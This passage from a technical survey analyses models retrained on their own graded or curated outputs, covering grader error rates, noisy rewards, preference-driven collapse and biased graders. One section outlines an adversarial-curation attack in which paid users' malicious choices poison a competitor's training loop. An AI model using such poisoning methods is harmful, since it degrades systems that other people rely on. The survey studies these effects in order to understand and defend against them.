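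The grader with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5 has a breakdown point of about 0.55. When the generator is wrong 80% of the time, well above that point, selection raises the correct share from 20% to 23%, but the classifier still learns the wrong labels. A generator that is wrong 30% of the time needs no grader in this setting, because most of its labels are already correct.

In the odds recursion, the same rise to 23% counts as progress because the next model is assumed to reproduce the whole mixture. Riis draws a related distinction for text models, which pass on the full distribution they have learned when they sample but only their top choices when they always pick the most likely continuation. The same weak grader could therefore improve a loop that samples but fail in one that keeps only the most probable answer.

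Most language tasks have many possible wrong answers, so requiring a majority of training examples to be correct is too strict. The correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one to become the model's top choice. A training set that is 23% correct may be good enough if the errors are scattered, but not if half of the examples share the same mistake.

### Testing the breakdown point

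Feng and colleagues tested the formula on the matrix eigenvalue task, where perplexity had failed as a grader. They trained the generator on 200,000 examples and had it label up to ten million new matrices. Their artificial graders accepted every solution that was correct to within 1%, plus a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. They then trained a new transformer from scratch on the accepted solutions.

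Without grading, the new model did worse than the generator even with ten million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from. With a perfect grader, accuracy nearly doubled. With the largest dataset, the new model overtook the generator when p* was about 0.65. That value corresponds to a grader that accepts all correct solutions and about 54% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.46. Graders with a lower positive J improved the training data, but not enough for the new model to match the generator.

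Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, where the theory puts the turning point. That match is doubtful, because the generator's single best guess was right only about 20% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 0.80. If so, only about a third of the solutions accepted at the turning point were correct, and the new model improved even though most of them were wrong. This is possible because an eigenvalue problem has many possible wrong answers. The experiment is stronger evidence for using p* to rank graders than for the exact threshold.

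Their other experiment used news summaries, which can't be clearly divided into right and wrong. They measured quality with Rouge-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, and extended φ and ψ to these graded scores. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on an eighth of a dataset with 307,000 training articles and used it to summarise all the articles. They then trained a new copy of Llama-2 on the best-scoring eighth, quarter or half of the summaries.

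A perfect grader, which ranked summaries by their Rouge-1 scores, gave the best results. Training on only the top eighth produced a better model than training on every human-written summary in the dataset. This grader had a considerable advantage because it used the human summaries and the same measure as the final test.

A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator but was a poor grader. When Feng and colleagues used it to select the summaries to which it assigned the lowest perplexity, it did about as well as random selection. Selecting by Llama-2's own perplexity worked better and produced a model that outperformed the generator. The measured values of p* correctly predicted this order.

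They suggest that Llama-2 favours examples that are easy to learn, while Llama-3's preferences correlate less with the quality of Llama-2's writing. The selection also chose among outputs for different articles, most of them new to the generator, so it changed which articles the next model learned from, whereas in the eigenvalue task perplexity was only used to choose between answers to the same problem. A model's skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to its value as a grader, and the acceptance rates that matter are those on the generator's actual outputs.

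### When retraining adds its own errors

A small positive J can fail to improve the model because retraining can lose some of the ability that selection has concentrated in the data, as the eigenvalue models trained from scratch show. A simple illustration adds this loss to the odds recursion. Its numbers are invented, and real retraining errors may not follow the same rule.

Suppose the grader selects a training set as before, but a fraction μ of the good outputs turns bad when the next model tries to reproduce them. If g is the current good share, the next one is

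(1 − μ) × g × TPR / (g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR)

The share stops changing when it equals g. Solving for that point gives

final good share = 1 − μ × TPR/J

For the grader with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5, an error rate of μ = 0.05 limits the good share to 70%, however many rounds the developer runs. It also slows progress, so a share that starts at 20% reaches about 37% after eight rounds, compared with 52% under perfect retraining.

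The final share falls to zero when μ reaches J/TPR, which is one sixth in this example. Beyond that point, retraining removes good outputs faster than selection can increase their share, even though J is still positive. The chemist Manfred Eigen found a comparable limit for self-replicating molecules, called the error threshold, above which copying errors are too frequent for natural selection to maintain the best sequence.

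A stricter grader with the same J allows more retraining error. With a TPR of 0.15 and an FPR of 0.05, J is still 0.1, but the same 5% retraining error now gives a final share of 92.5%, and the threshold rises to two thirds. If the grader never accepts a bad output, the final share is 1 − μ. More rounds cannot raise these limits, so once a loop has levelled off, the developer has to improve either the grader or the retraining.

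### When sampling noise hides the signal

Chance can also defeat a weak signal. Through Wright–Fisher drift, a rare good output can disappear before selection has had time to help it. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a gene variant eventually takes over a population. Applied to a loop with N accepted outputs per round, it becomes

chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

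where x is the starting share of good outputs and s is their relative advantage per round, roughly TPR/FPR − 1. Like the retraining example, this is an illustration and not a measurement of a real model.

Take N = 1,000 and a starting share of 1%, or ten good outputs.

| Advantage per round | Example of TPR and FPR | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.50005 and 0.5 | 1.1% |
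| 0.01 | 0.505 and 0.5 | 18% |

With an advantage of 0.0001, the grader is technically informative but makes almost no difference. Even at 0.01, the good outputs die out more than four times out of five. A larger sample would help, because the formula depends on N multiplied by s. With 100,000 accepted outputs per round, an advantage of 0.0001 also gives the good outputs an 18% chance of taking over from a 1% start.

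These advantages are tiny, and the grader with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5 would nearly always succeed from the same start with 1,000 outputs. But 1,000 may overstate how much data affects what the model learns about one problem. If only eight accepted answers carry over for each problem, and one of them is right, the formula gives even this grader only about a one-in-three chance that right answers take over. Neural networks also learn from similar problems, so the effective sample is usually larger than eight, but it can't be inferred from the size of the dataset alone.

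Rad and colleagues describe the same noise in GRPO. The typical fluctuation in each update shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of answers in the group. A lower learning rate also shrinks the fluctuations, because no single batch can move the model far.

### Problems that the model never solves

Even a perfect grader cannot select a right answer that the model never produces. In the odds recursion, zero odds stay at zero. The drift equation has the same limitation, since a model that starts with p = 1 stays at p = 1.

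*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a way around this that requires only poor outside help. Each round, the model tries every problem k times, and a perfect grader keeps a correct answer wherever there is one. An outside labeller, such as a person, answers the remaining problems and may get most of them wrong. These outside answers go into the training set unchecked.

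The labeller only has to get some minimum fraction β of the problems right, whichever problems it receives. Amin and colleagues prove that the model's error then falls below any target ε, with high probability, once the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

Here α is the total weight given to each round's outside answers. The number of times the model tries each problem, k, must also grow roughly as 1/β.

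The proof requires only an occasional right answer from the labeller. When the labeller solves a problem, the next model gives that answer some probability. Repeated sampling then produces the answer, the grader accepts it, and it gains weight in every later training set. The labeller's wrong answers get little weight, and the grader rejects them when the model repeats them.

For a target error of 5% and α = 0.05, a labeller who is right half the time needs 13 rounds, while one who is right only 5% of the time needs 115. With 7,000 problems, the required number of attempts per problem also rises from 28 to 367. Success is still guaranteed with the less accurate labeller, but it may take too much computation to be useful.

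The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions, that the model reproduces its training data perfectly and that the labeller keeps solving a fraction β of the problems even when only the hardest remain. A perfect grader could also check the labeller's answers directly, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this simpler method would be just as fast in their theoretical model. They argue that with that method people would run out of easy problems, whereas an improving model could give them near-correct solutions to repair. They add that automatic checks are usually easier to build for a model's own answers than for human ones.

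The experiments applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for five rounds on school maths problems (GSM8K) and basic Python problems (MBPP). The labeller was the original Gemma, which got extra attempts at the problems the current model had failed. In the version shown here, it returned its correct answers to a problem if it produced any, and otherwise a random wrong answer. The figures are accuracy on test problems.

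| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own answers, correct ones only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

In the maths task, adding imperfect outside answers clearly beat filtering alone. Using answers from a weaker labeller, half of which were wrong, still gave 43.8%. Adding the extra data helped more than focusing on failed problems. On the Python test, all the methods that used correct answers had similar results, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems.

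The labeller was the same pretrained model given more attempts, and an answer key helped to select its outputs, so it was not independent in the way a person would be. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence of the value of extra search on hard problems than of the value of poor human labels.

### Noisy rewards in newer experiments

Experiments published in 2026 gave conflicting results on how much noise reinforcement learning tolerates. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the Python problems of MBPP. In their main experiment, they sometimes flipped all the test results for every answer in a group, so that passes became failures and vice versa. The score is the average share of unit tests passed, with a deduction for answers without properly marked code.

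The model trained without noise averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. Models trained with up to 20% noise scored within one percentage point of that. Scores were 1.4 points lower at 25% noise and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and they dropped substantially at 40% noise and above. Since both error rates equal the noise rate, J is 0.6 at 20% noise, 0.4 at 30% and 0.2 at 40%.

Plesner and colleagues warn against reading this as a safe limit. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise also did not affect the formatting deduction, so the model could learn to present its code properly even when the test results were worthless. Some of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from that.

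Their main experiment also used an unusually mild kind of noise, which flipped all the results in a group together. Such a flip reverses GRPO's update for that group. If it happens with probability q below 1/2, the average update still points the right way, at 1 − 2q times its normal size (ignoring the formatting deduction and GRPO's limits on large updates). When errors affect answers separately, they can scramble the ranking within a group. The table shows final scores for both kinds of noise when 10% of the results were wrong.

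| What the noise flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all answers in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all answers in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The noise that affected each answer separately lowered scores by about two to five points. The odds recursion and Rad and colleagues' experiments assume this kind of random error. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the noise rate alone clearly does not determine the result.

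Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but more of the programs the small judge accepted were wrong. These were single runs, and each judge graded a different model's outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the reason for the gap.

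Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined a claim by Shao and colleagues (2025) that a model could learn maths almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. In a sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker had missed equivalent ways of writing the same answer. After a fuller check with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, plus manual review of samples, they removed 16.4% of the dataset.

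Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two other groups of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Replacing the keys with random numbers made the model perform worse still, below its level before training.

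Smaller amounts of noise did less damage. With wrong answer keys for 10% of the problems, accuracy fell by 1.5%. With 50%, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by more than 3%, and none of the five tested alternatives to standard GRPO recovered the lost accuracy. Training on entirely wrong keys also reduced pass@k below the untrained model's for every tested k above 1.

Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so a misleading update in one pass could be offset in the next, but in Zhu and Kang's data a wrong answer key stayed wrong. On such a problem, the grader rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong one every time, so more training reinforces the mistake. The grader's J for that problem is negative even if its average J over the dataset is high.

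The wrong answer keys were also plausible mistakes, because they came from the same model's earlier attempts. The model already tended to give these answers, so during training it earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong keys than from the correct ones.

Mistakes in real datasets also persist. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The theory of random errors applies best to a grader whose mistakes change each time it grades the same problem, but the mistakes in an answer key stay the same.

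## How the strength of selection trades quality against diversity

A grader that only separates right from wrong has no further effect once the wrong outputs are gone. Selection based on people's preferences between pictures, or on a reward model's continuous scores, can keep favouring the best of an already good set. Even if the scores measure exactly what the developer wants, this selection reduces diversity, by an amount that depends on how strongly and for how long the loop selects.

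### Choosing one of several candidates

The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each prompt and lets them request a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects pictures users chose this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on such choices.

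In their model, users choose each example in the next training set from K candidates generated by the current model. They pick a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r), where the reward r measures how much they like it. Between two candidates whose rewards differ by 0.1, users pick the better one 52.5% of the time. If the rewards differ by 3, they pick the better one 95% of the time.

Ferbach and colleagues assume perfect retraining on unlimited data, so the next model produces each output x exactly as often as users picked it:

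p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 other candidates. It can never exceed K, so with four candidates no output can more than quadruple its share in one round. As K grows, luck in the choice of competitors averages out, and the update approaches

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r) under p_t

In the limit of many candidates per round, each round multiplies the odds between two outputs by the exponential of their reward difference. When the differences are small, a round with K candidates shifts the log-odds by about (K − 1)/K as much. Going from two candidates to four therefore strengthens selection about as much as going from four to a thousand.

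This ceiling exists because users choose probabilistically, and it disappears when a developer always keeps the top-scoring candidate. With 100 candidates, that candidate comes from the top 1% of the model's outputs 63% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does.

### A slight preference over many rounds

Suppose pictures come in warm or cold colours and are otherwise equally good, but warm pictures have a reward 0.1 higher. The table shows what happens to them in the large-K limit.

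| Rounds | Odds multiplied by | Warm share, from 50% | Warm share, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 100 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

When users are close to indifferent between warm and cold pictures, their choices still nearly eliminate cold pictures within 50 rounds. Using fewer candidates (K) slows this loss but does not prevent it. Starting from 50%, warm pictures reach about 93% after 50 rounds with K = 2 and 98% with K = 4.

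After t rounds in this limit, the probability of each output is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)). Multiplying every reward by five therefore has the same effect as running five times as many rounds. Weaker selection moves the model through the same sequence of distributions more slowly, as with Yi and colleagues' biased grader. In a real loop, each extra round also adds sampling noise and retraining errors.

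Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a model to human preferences, leads to models on the same path. It usually maximises

average reward − β × KL(model, starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, with weight β. The solution is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β). The loop reaches this same distribution after t rounds if β = 1/t, so 50 rounds of selecting preferred pictures correspond to RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.02. Training in the loop uses neither scores nor rejected pictures.

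Because of this equivalence, the idealised loop achieves the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence from the starting model, so it moves no further from that model than its gain in reward requires. But a developer using RLHF picks one point on the path by choosing β, while the loop keeps moving along it, with a weaker effective penalty each round, until someone stops it.

### Selection uses up the variation it needs

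Ferbach and colleagues also prove a lower bound on each round's improvement. If r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach, then

average exp(r) next round ≥ average exp(r) now + (K − 1)/K × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

The variance of exp(r) measures how much the current outputs differ in quality. If they all have the same reward, the model does not change. In the large-K limit, each update raises the average of exp(r) by exactly its variance divided by its current average. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is a closely related result in population genetics.

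For example, suppose exp(r) is 2 for one output in ten and 1 for the rest. In the limit, the odds of getting one of the better outputs double every round.

| Round | Share of better outputs | Variance of exp(r) | Gain in next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 88% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The variance rises at first because the better outputs start out rare, so early rounds can increase both quality and this kind of variety. Later rounds reduce the variance. Ferbach and colleagues show that the sum of the variance over all rounds is finite. The variance therefore approaches zero, and the average of exp(r) approaches its maximum.

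The loop has to eliminate only variation in reward. The probabilities of outputs with equal rewards grow or shrink by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided that the starting model gave those outputs some probability.

The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the score distinguishes between outputs. If a test suite only passes or fails programs, all passing programs tie, and in theory they all survive. A reward model that scores to several decimal places produces few ties, so by the same theorem hardly any variety survives. Treating every output above some score as equally good would preserve more variety. Even then, with a finite training set, Wright–Fisher drift would slowly reduce variety among the tied outputs.

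### Bias amplification on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They started with an image generator trained on the 50,000 training photographs. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them for retraining. The rewards came from an image classifier with 92.4% accuracy.

In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, so a clear aeroplane scored nearly 5 points higher than a clear picture of anything else. In the large-K limit, one round with a reward gap of 5 has the same effect as 50 rounds with a gap of 0.1. The average reward rose steadily, and the model collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds.

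Another experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. The reward did not refer to any particular class, but the classes became more and more unequal because the classifier is surer about some classes than others, and selecting confident images also selects those classes. Ferbach and colleagues multiplied confidence by 15, so even one extra percentage point of confidence adds 0.15 to the reward, more than the preference for warm colours in the earlier example. Three independent runs gave similar curves.

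FID got much worse in both experiments, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the unequal classes. But precision improved, and because it measures how closely individual generated images resemble real ones, a developer who looked at images one by one would have seen progress.

### Several preferences at once

Collapse is unavoidable without real data when a loop runs indefinitely on only its latest selected outputs, using one fixed score that has a single best output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) says earlier work suggests this is true of training without real data in general, which is too strong even for Ferbach and colleagues' own model. A developer can stop early, and outputs tied for the best score survive. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the model stays near its starting point if enough of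 each training set is sampled from the initial model, and these samples need not be real data.

Falahati and colleagues change the assumption of one score. For each place in the training set, selection uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise. The two rewards could represent two groups of users. In the large-K limit,

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × [q × exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(x))/Z₂]

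where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). If the favourites of the first group become rare, Z₁ falls, and that group's choices boost the remaining ones more strongly. Averaging the two rewards into one score would remove this protection, because the average is again a single fixed score.

The proof assumes that the two groups' favourite outputs do not overlap, that the starting model produces both, and that the share of all other outputs falls every round. The final share of the first group's favourites is then close to q, and it approaches q as the groups' preferences diverge.

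The simplest case shows how much depends on that distance. Suppose there are only two kinds of output, A and B. The reward of A is higher by Δ for the first group, and the reward of B is higher by Δ for the second. For q up to one half, the update gives a final share for A of

(q − (1 − q)κ) / (1 − κ), with κ = exp(−Δ)

or zero if this is negative.

| Reward gap Δ | Final share of A, q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 50% |
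|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 28% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | 30% | 50% |

A minority that makes 10% of the choices keeps its favourites only if it would pick A over B more than 90% of the time in a direct comparison. For a minority that makes 30% of the choices, the threshold is 70%. Below these thresholds, the loop eliminates A even though some users still prefer it.

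The number of candidates per choice, K, sets another limit. If a group makes a fraction q of all choices, a rare output A can be at most K times as common among that group's choices as among the candidates. If the majority never picks A when it has an alternative, A dies out whenever q is below 1/K. With Midjourney's four pictures, a 20% minority would eventually lose its favourites however strong its preference, and a 30% minority's favourites would end up as about 12% of the output.

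Compromises can also end the diversity. If the two groups have equal weight and strongly opposed favourites, an output that both quite like becomes more common every round and eventually replaces both favourites, provided its reward is less than 0.69 below the maximum for both groups. The proof rules this out by assuming that everything outside the two sets of favourites becomes less common. In a simulation by Falahati and colleagues with points on a plane, the model likewise settled on a compromise when the two groups' ideal points were less than about 2 units apart.

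They interpret the limit as a fair bargain. When the two groups' tastes are well separated, the final mixture is the weighted Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, weighted by q and 1 − q. The result compares only mixtures of the two groups' favourites, so it does not show that the loop finds the best compromise.

### Tests with several rewards

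Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 set-up for 25 rounds, with each reward favouring a different class. Class entropy is zero if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The last column gives the entropy that would result if the class shares matched the reward weights exactly.

| Rewards and weights | FID | Class entropy | Entropy at exact weights |
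|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Two, 10/90 | 90.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Two, 30/70 | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Two, 40/60 | 80.2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Two, 50/50 | 77.6 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Three, equal | 64.2 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Five, equal | 35.9 | 1.69 | 1.61 |

Balanced rewards clearly preserved variety, but unbalanced ones did not. With weights of 30 and 70, the entropy implies that about 99% of the images belonged to a single class, whereas the theory for well-separated rewards predicts a 30/70 split. Having few candidates per choice would produce this pattern, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. The improvement from adding rewards is also partly a result of how FID is measured, since each extra reward favors another class in FID's reference data.

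A version with learned reward models is more informative because those rewards are not defined in terms of classes. Falahati and colleagues used three existing models of human image preferences. FID ended at roughly 60 to 72 with one reward, 52 to 58 with two, and about 44 with all three. Variation in a given reward survived mainly when that reward was used for selection.

They also ran two experiments on text. In one, a small GPT-2 model trained on texts selected for closeness to one of two target lengths, and lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. This is weak evidence about purely synthetic loops, because new outputs were added to an initial pool of 1,000 human-written passages. The other experiment fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds on its own selected answers, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting for only one damaged the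 other. Using both rewards equally kept helpfulness and safety competitive and preserved more varied wording, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. Perplexity on held-out text still rose to about 6, compared with 8 or 9 under a single reward, so the second reward slowed the degradation but did not stop it.

### Malicious choices

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. A fraction φ of the choices follows a malicious reward r̃, and the rest follow the genuine reward r. Their update has the same form as that of Falahati and colleagues, with the attackers as the second group, so the mechanism that protects a minority's preferences also protects the attackers'.

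In the large-K limit, it changes the average of exp(r) each round by

(1 − φ) × Var(exp(r)) / average exp(r) + φ × Cov(exp(r), exp(r̃)) / average exp(r̃)

If the attackers tend to favour outputs that genuine users also like, the covariance is positive and the average keeps rising. Wei and Zhang conclude that the model still converges to the genuine users' favourites in this case. If the covariance is negative, they cannot guarantee this convergence, and the average may fall or oscillate.

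The loop can retain good outputs even when the covariance is negative. In the earlier example, exp(r) is 2 for good outputs and 1 for the others. If the attackers' preferences are exactly opposite, so that r̃ = −r, the good share settles at 2 − 3φ for φ between one third and two thirds. Attackers with 40% of the choices would therefore hold the good share at 80%. Below one third, good outputs take over completely, and above two thirds they disappear. More decisive attackers need fewer choices to preserve the outputs they target, because in the large-K limit a group that always picks its target never loses it entirely.

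Wei and Zhang also design attacks. The attacking company learns the genuine preferences from its own users' pairwise comparisons of outputs, then searches for a limited number of comparisons to reverse. The search objective favours a strongly negative covariance but penalises distance from the genuine reward. The company then trains a reward model on the altered data and has the malicious users follow it. Wei and Zhang report that the attacks were effective on synthetic and real datasets, and they argue that mixing in real data is not a sufficient defence.

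### Preferences that change with exposure

Users may also come to like what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents each output as a list of features and users' taste as a matching list of weights. The reward is higher when the two align. After each round, the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

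With one fixed preference, the loop ends at the best-liked output wherever it starts. Under this rule, any single output can be a final state, because users who see nothing else come to prefer it. An accidental lead from sampling noise can become a real preference. Suppose there are two kinds of output with unrelated features, users have no initial preference, and one kind happens to make up 51% of the output. With fixed tastes, its share would stay at 51%. If β is 0.1 and choices are moderately sharp (a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 per round), its share reaches 70% after 20 rounds and about 99% after 30.

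Wei and colleagues' theorem covers a much narrower case. It guarantees that an output takes over if users' taste is already close to that output's features and the model already produces it nearly all the time. When the outputs' features are unrelated, the model must already produce it more than 87.5% of the time. More candidates speed up the takeover. If two outputs have identical features, selection cannot favor one over the other. The rule assumes that exposure makes people like things more. If they grew tired of what they saw, the same loop would push back towards variety.

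The experiment again used CIFAR-10. Each round generated 10,000 images, and 5,000 of them went into the training set. When users initially wanted only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats similarly came to dominate when users initially wanted cats. Replacing 90% of each training set with real photographs kept the classes nearly equal in both cases.

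These runs are a weak test of whether changing tastes matter. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the original taste kept 82% of its weight after 20 rounds, and that taste already favoured the class that won. A fixed preference would have produced the same winners. They report that other values of β changed how fast tastes moved but not the takeover. A stronger test would be to run identical loops with nearly neutral users and check whether different classes win.

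## How systematic grader errors steer the loop

A grader that wrongly accepts one kind of answer selects for that kind, so the model produces more of it after each round of training. Unlike random errors, these errors compound, and the error rates that a developer measured at the start no longer hold.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 79% contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% contain one particular mistake that the grader always misses. The grader catches all the ordinary mistakes, but it also rejects one right answer in ten at random. Its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.0125, so J is 0.89. With perfect retraining, the loop develops like this:

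| Rounds completed | Right answers | Accepted by the grader | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 91.3% | −0.1 |
| 29 | 48.5% | 95.1% | −0.1 |
| 50 | 9.3% | 99.1% | −0.1 |

The first round removes the ordinary mistakes. The only wrong answers left are the kind the grader always accepts, so the FPR jumps to 100%. Each later round multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1/0.9, because the grader accepts only 90% of right answers. Wrong answers outnumber right ones after 29 rounds, while the acceptance rate, which is all the developer can see, keeps rising. If the grader accepted every right answer, J would fall only to zero, and about 5% of answers would stay wrong.

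The current J still gives the right direction in each round, but the J measured before the loop began does not.

### A grader with its own estimate

Yi and colleagues work out what a consistent bias does in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from features x using unknown weights θ*. The first model learns from real data. In each round, the current model generates new values of y, the grader accepts some of them, and the next model learns only from those. The grader has its own idea of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an example if

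|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here σ_c is the grader's estimate of the normal amount of noise, and a smaller r makes the grader stricter. The grader's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The model receives only the accepted examples, not θ_c.

The mechanism is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose a model has to estimate the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true mean is 0, but a small real sample has given an estimate of −0.6. The grader's centre is 0.2, and it accepts any value within a fixed distance of that. Each round, the model generates a very large number of values around its current estimate, and the average of the accepted ones becomes the new estimate. The standard formulas for a truncated bell curve, which Yi and colleagues use in their proofs, give these estimates:

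| Round | Grader accepts within 2 | Grader accepts within 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both loops end at 0.2, but stricter selection changes how fast they get there and the best time to stop. With the lenient grader, the model reaches the true mean after five rounds and then moves away from it. With the strict grader, it comes closest to the true mean after one round.

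The estimate moves because the grader rejects more of the generated values on the side away from the grader's centre. When the estimate is close to that centre, each round multiplies the distance between them by the variance of the accepted values, which is about 0.77 for the lenient grader and 0.29 for the strict one. Without a grader, this factor is 1, as in the earlier bell-curve loop, and the estimate has no tendency to move in either direction.

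In the regression model with p features and noise variance σ², Yi and colleagues prove that some factor ρ below 1 bounds the expected squared distance D_k from θ_c after k rounds:

D_k ≤ ρ^(2k) × D_0 + pσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

The sum runs over rounds j from 0 to k − 1, and n_j is the number of accepted examples per direction in round j. The first term is the starting distance, which decays to zero. The second is sampling noise, with older noise counting for less. If every round accepts the same number n of examples per direction, the noise term is at most pσ²ρ/((1 − ρ²)n), which is about 1.9σ²/n for the lenient grader above. If n_j grows without limit, the noise vanishes and the model converges to θ_c.

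Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- With an unbiased grader, the model converges to the truth.
- With a mildly biased one, it usually improves at first, because filtering removes noise, and then levels off or gets worse.
- With a strongly biased one, it ends up worse than it started.

When sample sizes grow, the final squared error equals the squared bias, so the loop improves on the first model only if the grader is closer to the truth than that model was. In a simulation with a bias of 1, 60 rounds and samples growing from 100 to 5,500, the estimates moved to the grader's centre, and did so faster when r was smaller.

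If a grader rejects values above a cut-off but accepts everything below it, the accepted range has no centre. Each round lowers the average, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate falls without bound.

### When a single round helps

Yi and colleagues also split the error after one round into three parts. There is noise from the finite synthetic sample, leftover noise from the real data, and the bias that the grader introduces. For the bell curve, in units of its variance, these are approximately

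m₂/n₁ + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₁²

where n₀ is the number of real examples and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The other symbols describe what the grader would accept from the true distribution: m₁ is how far the accepted values' average lies from the true mean, m₂ is their variance, and m₃ measures how lopsided they are. An unbiased grader has m₁ = m₃ = 0. The error before the round is 1/n₀.

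The strict grader above has an m₂ of 0.29. If it were unbiased and synthetic data were plentiful, one round would remove about 92% of the squared error. Only further rounds can remove the rest, because the accepted values still depend on the first model's estimate, however much synthetic data is added.

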